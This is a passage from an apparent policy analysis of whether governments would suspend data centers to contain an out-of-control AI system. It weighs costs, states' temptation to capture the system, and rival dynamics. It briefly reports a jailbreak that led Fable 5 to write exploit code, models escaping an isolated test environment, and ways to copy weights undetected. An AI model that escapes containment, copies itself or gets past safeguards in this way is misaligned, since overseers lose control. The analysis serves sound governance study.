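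Switching the surviving systems on again took much longer than switching them off. Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that 357 of the 709 systems were running after three weeks. If the early count of destroyed systems was right, more than 250 that the fire had not destroyed were still off. Before restoring power, technicians had to repair the cooling and clean dust out of equipment, work that a planned suspension would not require. But the auditors also blamed poor preparation. The agency had set no target times for recovery and began with the most damaged rooms, regardless of which services they held. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

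The government approved 178.2 billion won in emergency spending on the recovery, about half of the highest estimate of the total loss. Most of the money went to new equipment, an expense that a host state should avoid if it shuts its machines down in an orderly way. It could also avoid some of the delay by deciding beforehand which services to restart first.

The estimates omit some losses. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that civil servants permanently lost the files on their shared drive, which had no backup, and that families had trouble booking cremations.

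### Why accidents are a poor guide

A planned suspension could cost less than an accidental outage of the same size, because the government can choose the hour, warn hospitals, let operators save their work and leave some machines on. However, even a few hours' notice might be too much if the AI system could use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

In other ways a suspension could cost far more. During an ordinary outage, customers can switch to another provider or site, but a suspension of all large AI data centers would remove those alternatives too. Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf showed what happens when several sites fail at once. Amazon's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones and can survive the loss of one, according to Tom's Hardware, but the strikes took out two. Several of the country's largest banks reported disruptions, as did Careem, a ride and delivery company.

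Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the Middle East. During a loss of control, that advice could be dangerous, because the AI system might travel with the work or follow it. The host state might have to forbid transfers abroad until someone had checked them, which would increase the irreplaceable fraction and therefore C.

Companies also end an accidental outage as soon as they can, whereas a suspension has to last until somebody has established that the danger is over. The Gulf case is closer to a suspension, since nobody knew when the next drone would arrive. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026), and *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) describes services as still disrupted on 11 March.

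These accidents differ from an AI suspension mainly in what they stopped. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers in offices and airports, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Parametrix itself warned insurers not to rely on that event alone when modelling cloud failures. The other accidents disabled databases, logins and payments. A government that could stop only the AI and leave other services running might do much less harm than any of these cases suggest. The closest example is an American order of June 2026.

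### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an order that, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

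The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that other models, including much weaker ones, could do the same. This makes the order look like an overreaction, although Anthropic was not a neutral judge. According to *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres*, the White House also said that the model had reached a foreign entity tied to the Chinese government, but a source close to the company disputed this.

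On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

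Users abroad lost the model without warning and without having done anything wrong. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British member of Parliament Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost. It was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could return to what they had used the week before. The loss would have been much greater if hospitals had relied on the model for a year.

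The political reaction was out of proportion to any such loss. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls other people's infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to pool computing with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes companies in India learning that Washington could revoke their access without consulting them. The order strengthened an existing movement. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that the law also aims to prevent suppliers from having a "kill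 switch" over sensitive public computing.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting the machines in France would not stop Washington from switching off an American service that runs on them. As a remedy, some European researchers wanted a large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

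The Fable 5 order is good evidence that a suspension damages confidence, though it is poor evidence about lost output. Nineteen days without one new model led politicians in several countries to call for other suppliers. Graeme Harrison, a Canadian investor, wrote that the order would discourage investment in the largest AI training sites outside the United States, because nobody would finance a site whose product Washington might ban. The prediction suits Harrison's business, since his company runs finished models instead of training new ones. Still, a host state that has switched off its data centers once has to expect similar doubts about them.

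### Investment, borrowing and jobs

The four largest American builders of data centers planned to spend $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A nine-day shutdown would barely affect a 30-year lease, but lenders may raise their rates if they think a foreign warning can stop the tenant's income at any time.

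Much of the money spent on data centers is borrowed. In late November, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports the Bank's concern that stress in one area could easily spread to others. A company whose data centers are switched off still owes interest, and a missed payment could hurt banks and pension funds, even those that have never used its data centers.

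Investors were already nervous about technology companies, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5%. One of investors' worries was that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If the prospect of slower construction can contribute to such a fall, an order to switch off working data centers could presumably cause another.

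A fall in share prices makes people spend less, but it is not itself lost output, so C should not include all of it. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimate that a dollar of stock market wealth changes yearly spending by 3.2 cents. If a suspension reduced the value of shares owned by the host state's citizens by $250 billion, and prices stayed down, they would spend about $8 billion less over the next year. That is more than the $7 billion net benefit of suspending in the base case, so the state would refuse. A finance minister who expected prices to recover within a week could ignore most of this drop in spending.

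The effect on jobs is easier to exaggerate. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers in the United States is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Construction could continue during a short suspension, so these workers would be at risk only if investors cancelled projects. Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Some of those workers might welcome a suspension, but their former employers would have fewer people to do the work without AI.

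### Hospitals, banks and armed forces

Financial losses understate the harm that a suspension could do in a hospital. If doctors cannot read scans for a day, the accounts may record only some postponed appointments, while stroke patients may suffer permanent harm from delayed treatment. A government that counts deaths from an AI disaster in H would also have to include in C the deaths that a suspension might cause. Relatives of a patient who died during the suspension could hold the minister who ordered it responsible.

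Banks are vulnerable because their customers can panic. A few hours without card payments is a nuisance, but after several days people may start to doubt that their money is safe and queue for cash. Two days after the South Korean fire, some financial services were still down, even though the fire had hit a government building (Asia Business Daily's *Government*).

Armed forces now use the same commercial models as everyone else. After the Fable 5 order, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that drones, drone defences and cyber security all rely on the most capable models. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. Press accounts blame over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence, for a strike that killed about 120 children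 at a school, so generals may overestimate what they would lose without it. But a government that is at war or expects one would not value its targeting system by its effect on economic output.

The host state can leave military and hospital computing on, but it then has to be confident that the dangerous system is not running on those machines. A copy could also survive on any of them. If the exemptions halved both C and e, the compliance threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

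### A certain loss against an uncertain one

In the base case, the government sees a one-in-three chance that the danger is real, and if it is, a suspension lowers the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points. The suspension therefore has a one-in-30 chance of preventing a disaster. If 30 governments in this position all suspended, on average one would prevent a disaster. Each suspension would cost $60 billion, counting costs of all kinds, so together they would cost $1.8 trillion and avoid a loss of $2 trillion. That is a reasonable trade overall, but 29 of the 30 governments would bear the cost without preventing a disaster. The costs also come first, since output starts to fall within minutes and the disaster might be weeks away.

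Psychological research does not clearly show how leaders would choose between the certain cost of a shutdown and the risk of a larger loss. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. Officials who think this way would keep the data centers running and risk the larger loss. But when the choice was between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% accepted the certain loss, much as people do when they buy insurance. A government might therefore accept the cost of a shutdown more readily to avert an unlikely catastrophe than a fairly likely one. The participants, however, were individuals making hypothetical choices, without pressure from companies losing money every hour.

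Those companies would have to bear most of the loss. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10 to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses, because large companies carry much of their own risk and their policies had low limits. Outage policies also have waiting periods, typically three hours or longer for the Amazon region that failed in 2025, and many cyber policies exclude losses caused by a government order. Firms would then ask the government for compensation, which would shift part of the loss to taxpayers. Only payments from other countries would reduce the host state's total loss.

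### Why it is cheap to ask

The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites. Most other governments can therefore request a suspension with little fear of receiving such a request themselves. They would share in the protection from a suspension while the state hosting the data centers paid for it.

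A requesting state's own costs affect how much the host state can learn from its request. Suppose that a country with few data centers would suffer $500 billion of harm in a disaster, and that a suspension abroad would reduce the probability by the same tenth. If the danger were certain, the suspension would be worth $50 billion to that country. If the suspension would cost it only $1 billion, it should favor one whenever it thinks the probability of the danger is above 2%, compared with 30% for the host state. Even if the request is honest, the host state can conclude from it only that the other government puts the probability above 2%.

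A country that uses the host state's computing has more to lose by requesting a suspension than one that doesn't. British hospitals lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and if the United States agreed to a British request, British customers could lose service until the American data centers were switched back on. If Britain asked anyway, American officials could infer that it took the danger more seriously than a requesting country whose firms didn't use those data centers. A requesting state with significant data centers of its own would be more convincing still if it suspended them first.

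## The temptation to capture the system

A host state might refuse a suspension because it wants to capture the dangerous AI system for itself. Capture means taking control of the system, or copying it, to use or study it instead of disabling it. The system's value to the host state is K in the model.

### What the host state learns from the warning

A warning tells the host government that another state believes a very capable system is running at a site it may have known only as a building full of rented computers. A convincing warning would include details such as which networks the system broke into, how quickly, and past which defences. An intelligence agency would want the same details about a tool it might acquire. Better proof that the system is powerful therefore raises K as well as the host state's credence. The requesting state could describe the victims and leave out the methods,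 but the host state's technicians may need the methods to check the warning.

The value of the system depends on what the host state already has. The United States and China, whose companies build the leading models, might gain little from another model of similar strength. A country with large data centers but no leading developer could gain far more. If a foreign company rents the machines, its model's weights may be its most valuable secret, and an emergency order to isolate the building would give the host state's officials physical access to the machines that hold them. But if the developer has already published the weights, only later additions, such as extra training, are worth capturing.

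### Studying, copying and using

A government may want to study the system in order to defend against it. Smith and colleagues found that participants in RAND's exercises saw value in capturing and analysing versions of the rogue AI to learn how dangerous it was, where it came from and how to counter it. In every session, participants also wanted to attack it, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some participants in each session argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI.

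Copying the weights takes less planning than studying them, because an official can save them to a drive and let someone else decide later what to do with them. A government could switch off the data center as requested and keep the drive. The host state therefore gives up all of K only if the request includes deletion, or if the system must stay on for the state to capture what it wants. The second case is plausible because cutting the power erases the machines' working memory, which may hold the best record of what the system was doing.

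Using the system, for example to spy on other countries or speed up weapons research, is the most dangerous of the three aims because it gives the system computing power and a task again. Studying the system could make a state more tempted to use it, because learning to control it would remove the main objection. Other governments could not easily tell whether a state meant to study the system or use it, because the same copy would serve for both.

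### When capture looks worthwhile

Suppose the host state compares trying to capture the system with disabling it safely. It tries capture if

s·G > (1 − s)·D

Here s is its estimated chance of success, G is what it would gain, and D is its share of the damage if the attempt fails. The condition is the same as s > D / (G + D).

Suppose the captured system would be worth $100 billion. If a failed capture does as much harm as not suspending, D is e·H, or $200 billion in the base case. The state should then try if it puts its chance of success above 0.67. Now suppose that a failure would also cost other countries $800 billion. If the state counted their losses too, it would need a chance above 0.91. A state that puts s at 0.8 expects to gain $40 billion by trying, but the expected loss for the world as a whole, including that state, is $120 billion. The world's loss would be larger still if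 part of G is an advantage over rivals, because they lose what the host state gains.

The condition does not depend on how likely the host state thinks the warning is to be true. If the warning is false, there is nothing to capture and nothing to escape, so doubt reduces the expected gain and the expected damage in the same proportion. Convincing the host state that the danger is real will therefore not discourage capture. The requesting state has to convince it that the attempt would probably fail, or that much of the damage would fall on the host's own people.

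The condition also leaves out the cost of disabling the system. In the base case, a suspension costs $45 billion, excluding K. If the host state were sure of the danger and could avoid that cost by capturing the system, it would need only a 0.52 chance of success.

Officials could easily overestimate s. If they were as overconfident about capture as the NATO countries' officials in the earlier survey, and put s at 90% when it was 57%, they would expect an attempt to gain the state $70 billion on average, when it would actually lose $29 billion.

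### Several states with the same choice

Suppose copies of the system are running in five countries, and each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that capture is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one tries to capture the system. With 20 countries, that chance would be 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem in general. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful act, and any of them can carry it out alone, the probability that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The agents in their model all want what is best for everyone and are as likely to underestimate the value of the act as to overestimate it. The act still happens too often, because the most optimistic agent decides.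 In one of their examples, 20 nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one does so even though the other 19 decide against it.

Governments are less altruistic than these agents, which should make each one more likely to attempt capture. But their errors would not be independent, since governments that relied on the same technical report might make the same mistake. If all five always judged alike, the chance of an attempt would stay at 10%. The curse also complicates the earlier advice to approach every state where copies are running, because each government warned can help contain the system but also learns that there is something to capture.

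Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share information, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic, or put the decision to a vote. If the five states bound themselves to a majority vote, the chance of wrongly approving capture would fall from 41% to about 0.9%, but a state could still secretly make a copy.

An online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that rational agents can avoid some of these errors without communicating. An agent who cares only about the outcome should reason that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction would suggest they saw a problem. In one example, 15 agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and an agent with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time. The argument is less reassuring about capture, because a state can profit from its own copy even if another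 state has one, so its choice matters to it whatever the others do.

### The smallpox virus that nobody destroyed

After governments eradicated smallpox, which killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, they had to choose between destroying the remaining virus and keeping it. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975 but only two did by 1984, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. A WHO committee recommended in 1994 that both laboratories destroy their stocks, as *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* describes. In 1996, WHO's member states agreed that this should happen in June 1999.

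The laboratories still have the virus. By 2014, member states had met six times to set a date for destroying it and had put off the decision each time, according to The Independent. The newspaper quoted Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign: "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it." Member states again endorsed keeping the stocks in 2024 and plan another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, while WHO's *Smallpox* still describes the arrangement as "temporary retention".

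The official reason for keeping the smallpox virus is defensive, and it has been enough to justify keeping the stocks even as it has narrowed. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that a WHO-commissioned review concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. By 2019, WHO's advisers saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines beyond studies already approved, and they disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. They still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, which favours destroying the stocks. An American expert review had already called antiviral drugs the most compelling reason for keeping the virus, as the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) records.

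Opponents reply that scientists could recreate the virus if they needed it. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds that terrorists or hostile states might use the American and Russian stocks to justify developing biological weapons of their own. A captured AI system could similarly give other governments an excuse to capture one.

The smallpox stocks, whose destruction is now 27 years overdue, show how long a defensive reason can keep a dangerous thing in existence. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the smallpox emergency was over before the argument about the stocks began. Smallpox is also a poor weapon for any country whose own population is no longer vaccinated, while a captured AI system could be useful immediately, so the temptation to keep one should be stronger. A running copy would also be harder to contain than a frozen virus, which cannot look for a way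 out of the laboratory.

### EternalBlue and the flaws that agencies keep

Software flaws are a closer comparison because intelligence agencies keep them secret so they can use them. An agency that discovers a flaw in a common program can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, or stay silent and exploit the flaw to break into foreign computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret for several years and used it in a hacking tool called EternalBlue.

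A group called the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools in summer 2016. When the NSA realised that the group had EternalBlue, it alerted Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool the following month. On 12 May, attackers launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 300,000 machines, cost up to $4 billion and led British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Another attack, NotPetya, used the same tool in June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that each attack caused billions of dollars in damage.

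The NSA benefited from the flaw for years, while much of the damage fell on people in other countries, so in the capture calculation G is large and D is small. Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) thought the Shadow Brokers and users who had not installed the fix were more directly responsible for WannaCry than the NSA was.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the process some credit for the warning to Microsoft, which came only after the theft but which he thinks prevented a true disaster. He also wants the process strengthened, and praises a proposal for periodic reviews of the flaws that the government keeps secret.

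Another group of hackers, known as Buckeye, had apparently captured some of the NSA's tools before the leak. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the group was using them at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released theirs. The US government links Buckeye to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chinese intelligence repurposed NSA tools to attack private companies* (2019) lists suspected victims in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. In a statement published in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec said this was the first time it had seen attackers recover unknown tools used against them and then use them against others.

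How Buckeye got the tools is uncertain. The main theory, from Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian*, is that the group copied an attack from network traffic and later improved it. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer emergency team, considered the method unknown. Check Point Research also found strong evidence that a second Chinese group had obtained the original files of a different NSA tool. If the theory about Buckeye is right, its hackers found something powerful on their own network and used it, as a host state might do with an AI system.

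A hacking tool is easier to keep safely than an AI system. It does nothing until someone runs it, and experts can work out what it does by reading its code, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. A state that decides not to keep a hacking tool can disclose the software flaw the tool exploits so that the manufacturer can fix it, but publishing a dangerous model's weights would spread the danger.

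The theft of EternalBlue is still relevant, because a captured system could escape through theft as well as on its own. If the risk of theft were 5% a year, a state would have only a 60% chance of keeping its copy safe for ten years. That is below the 67% it needs in the example, even if the system never escapes on its own.

### Whether a state would want an escaped system

A government might reasonably decide that a system known to have escaped its makers is too dangerous to capture. The makers knew the system best and still lost control of it, which is evidence that s is low. Success could also provoke other states, since Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction implies that rivals would have a motive to sabotage the captured system. If their response cost the host state $50 billion, G would fall to $50 billion and the required chance of success would rise from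 0.67 to 0.80.

This should deter many governments, especially those with few AI experts. But officials can always blame the escape on the system's developers. OpenAI had disabled some of its models' safeguards before the models broke into Hugging Face, so a security service might conclude that its own staff would have been more careful. It might also expect to keep the capture secret, so that rivals wouldn't know to respond. And officials could easily approve the first step, because a model can't act while its weights sit on a disconnected drive.

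The same incident casts doubt on such confidence because the models also escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment. A government could keep the system in a room with no network connection, but to benefit from the system's output, it would have to pass that output to people or other machines. Capture is probably most tempting after an incident that shows impressive abilities and does little harm, because the system then looks valuable and manageable.

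### Joint custody and witnessed deletion

If the host state mainly wants to study the system, the requesting state can offer a way to do so without a secret copy. Technicians from both countries could save one encrypted copy and split the key so that neither government can open it alone. The copy would also preserve evidence in case people later claimed the danger had never existed. If the host state expected to get $10 billion of K's $15 billion from joint study, its compliance threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

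The smallpox laboratories are a partial model for this. WHO sends independent experts to inspect them, usually after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, when the inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. The inspections have continued despite the two countries' hostility over Ukraine. Inspectors visited the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026.

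These inspections cover only the virus stocks that the two countries have declared. In 2014, as Asher recounts, six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s turned up in a laboratory in Maryland, even though the United States had supposedly gathered all its samples in Atlanta decades earlier. If a government can lose track of its own vials, inspectors have little hope of finding a deliberately hidden copy of an AI system.

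Deleting the system in front of witnesses has the same weakness. Foreign technicians can watch the host state's staff overwrite or shred the drives. They can also fill a device's memory with random data and ask for all of it back, which shows that the device had no room for anything else. But these methods prove only that the weights are gone from the devices the witnesses examined. Copying weights does not change the original, so it leaves no shortfall like the one that might reveal a theft of uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a fast network link could send it elsewhere in under 15 minutes.

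Internet carriers' records might show that a copy was sent over the network, but not that someone carried one out of the building on a drive. A host state that had deleted everything would have trouble proving it, much as Iraq could not prove before 2003 that it no longer had banned weapons. Its rivals might assume that it had kept a copy and feel justified in keeping their own.

States could also study the system together and share what they learn without sharing the weights. Their findings might include the flaws that the system exploited and the signs by which network defenders could recognise it. WHO has a similar arrangement for smallpox. The live virus stays in the two laboratories, while WHO oversees the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers under specific rules. Joint study would increase the risk of theft, since each additional researcher with access could steal the system.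 The host state might also suspect that the requesting state had sent the warning to get access.

Sealing the copy would partly solve the unilateralist's curse. If five states each held a piece of the key and opening the copy required any three pieces, no single optimistic government could use it. This protects only the sealed copy, so the technicians would have to seal it before anyone made another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists emergency planning and the security of model weights among the questions researchers still have to answer. States would need to agree on custody before an emergency, because a host state could use two days of negotiations to make its own copy.

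## Fear that rivals will keep their systems running

A government that believes the warning and has no wish to capture the system can still refuse because it expects to be the only one that stops. While its data centers are off, rivals can win its customers and pull ahead in research. In the model, this expected loss is R, set at $15 billion in the base case, which could represent a 50% chance that rivals keep running and a $30 billion loss if they do. With the other numbers unchanged, the host state should refuse once it puts that chance above about 72%. If a rival runs copies of the same dangerous system, e is also lower, because the danger continues after the host state suspends its infrastructure.

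### A game with two states

Suppose two states both host copies of the system, and each has to decide whether to suspend its copy without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the host state's payoff comes first.

| | Rival suspends | Rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Host state suspends | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Host state keeps running | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

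If the host state thinks the rival will suspend with probability x, suspending is worth 3x on average and running is worth 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, so suspending is better only if x is above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states would rather suspend together than run together, but a state that expects the other to run should run too.

A one-half chance that the rival will suspend is harder to reach than it sounds, because the rival has to believe the warning, be able to act on it, and expect the host state to suspend too. If these are independent and the host state gives each an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 51%.

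Now suppose that running alone is worth 4 instead of 2. If x is the probability that the rival stops, running is worth 1 + 3x on average, while stopping is worth only 3x. Each state therefore keeps running regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3 by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because even a state that is certain its rival will stop does better by running.

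The payoff for stopping alone depends on how much a state cares about its position relative to others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a coefficient for how intense the rivalry is. By that measure, a state that stops alone becomes less secure even though it has lost nothing it had before. If the payoff for stopping alone in the trust dilemma were −2 instead of 0, the host state would need to be more than 75% sure that its rival would stop too.

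The same paper concludes that rivalry pushes states into a dangerous race, because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while misaligned AI is a future one. When a state is asked to suspend its AI infrastructure, misaligned AI is the more immediate risk, because the system is supposedly already out of control and a rival could seldom achieve dominance during a halt of a few days.

### Which game an emergency resembles

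*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous for everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on the stakes. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe less than they fear losing, both race. If the harm from a catastrophe would be greater, whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other, and if it would be great enough, both pause even without trust. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, since cutting corners could then decide who wins. The model also includes a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

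In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At levels in between, either behavior can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both models concern AI development over long periods, so they are only a rough guide to an emergency that lasts days.

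A rival's incentive to join a suspension depends largely on which systems it is running. If it has copies of the same dangerous system, continuing alone threatens its own population, and the situation is closer to a trust dilemma. If its systems are unaffected, it can keep running them safely and has little reason to stop.

The length of the suspension also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. These figures come from a scenario rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, a leader could stop for nine days and lose little of its lead. A pause of years is riskier because computing power keeps growing during it. After two years of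 a mutual pause, a follower that cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's main example, the agreement is no longer worth keeping after about 19 months.

Officials who decide hour by hour may also misjudge the race as a whole. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has a higher payoff than safe development in every round. Safe development is better for both players over the whole race only if the accumulated risk can exceed about 13%. A host state that repeatedly postpones suspension by an hour faces the same problem, since each hour benefits it and adds only a little danger.

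### Uneven requests

When a request names only the host state's facilities, the host state knows that the other side will keep its systems running. In the trust dilemma, x is then zero, so suspending yields 0 and carrying on yields 1. The requesting state may have an innocent reason, namely that the system is running nowhere else and switching off clean machines would contain nothing, but the host state still falls behind if it suspends.

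A suspension is harder to accept if the requesting state already leads the race, because it would protect that state's lead. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge to China. A government that says it cannot stop without losing its lead will have trouble persuading a rival that is further behind to stop first.

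The two sides could suspend together, but they might not agree on what counts as equal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts American AI computing at about nine times China's. If the United States had nine units and China had one, switching off half a unit each would raise the American advantage from 9:1 to 17:1. If each switched off half of its computing, the ratio would stay the same, but the United States would give up nine times as much as China. Either country could call the other's formula unfair, and they would have only hours to settle the dispute unless they had agreed on a formula beforehand. They have had chances to agree on one. In September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting.

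Parrack argues that the United States could slow its AI research without giving up its main advantage, which is a lead of years in computing rather than its lead of a few months in research. This is less reassuring about a suspension, because Parrack assumes that companies would keep serving customers while they slowed their research, whereas a suspension would switch off their computers. The computing advantage would return when the computers came back on, so the argument still partly applies if the suspension is short.

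### Free riding by smaller states

A small state with a few data centers is not in the AI race, but it may still refuse to suspend them because other countries' suspensions protect it whether or not it joins. Suppose its own suspension would lower the probability of disaster by 0.01, and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. Suspending is then worth at most $1 billion to it. If suspending costs $2 billion, it should refuse even if it is certain the danger is real. If the disaster would cost the whole world $10 trillion, the same suspension would be worth $100 billion to the world.

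Proof that the large powers have stopped helps in a trust dilemma but can make free riding worse, because foreign customers will pay well for any computing that is still available. The last state still running its infrastructure has a stronger reason to stop. If the AI system can survive only there, switching it off might lower the probability of disaster by 0.1, which is worth $10 billion to that state and easily justifies the cost. Free riding is therefore most tempting when several states are still running and each can tell itself that the others would defeat the effort anyway.

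Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few uncooperative states unless they had too many untracked chips. But a leading model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so a state too small to matter in the race could still keep the dangerous system running.

### Checking that others have stopped

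States can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they can catch cheating. Suppose two states agree to suspend their systems, and each will restart if it catches the other cheating in time. A state that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 4 if not, while an honest state gets 3. Cheating is then worse on average than honesty once the chance of detection is above one in three. Gan's model, with different payoffs, gives almost the same figure, 32%. The cost of checking also has to be low enough for both sides to accept, and in Gan's main example doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide new capabilities for a while, because a state that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

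These results are hard to apply to a loss of control. The penalty for cheating is that the other state restarts its systems, but few governments would switch a dangerous system back on to punish a rival. They could more credibly threaten to restart only the machines that their technicians had found clean. A one-in-three chance of detection is also far too low if the aim is to stop every copy.

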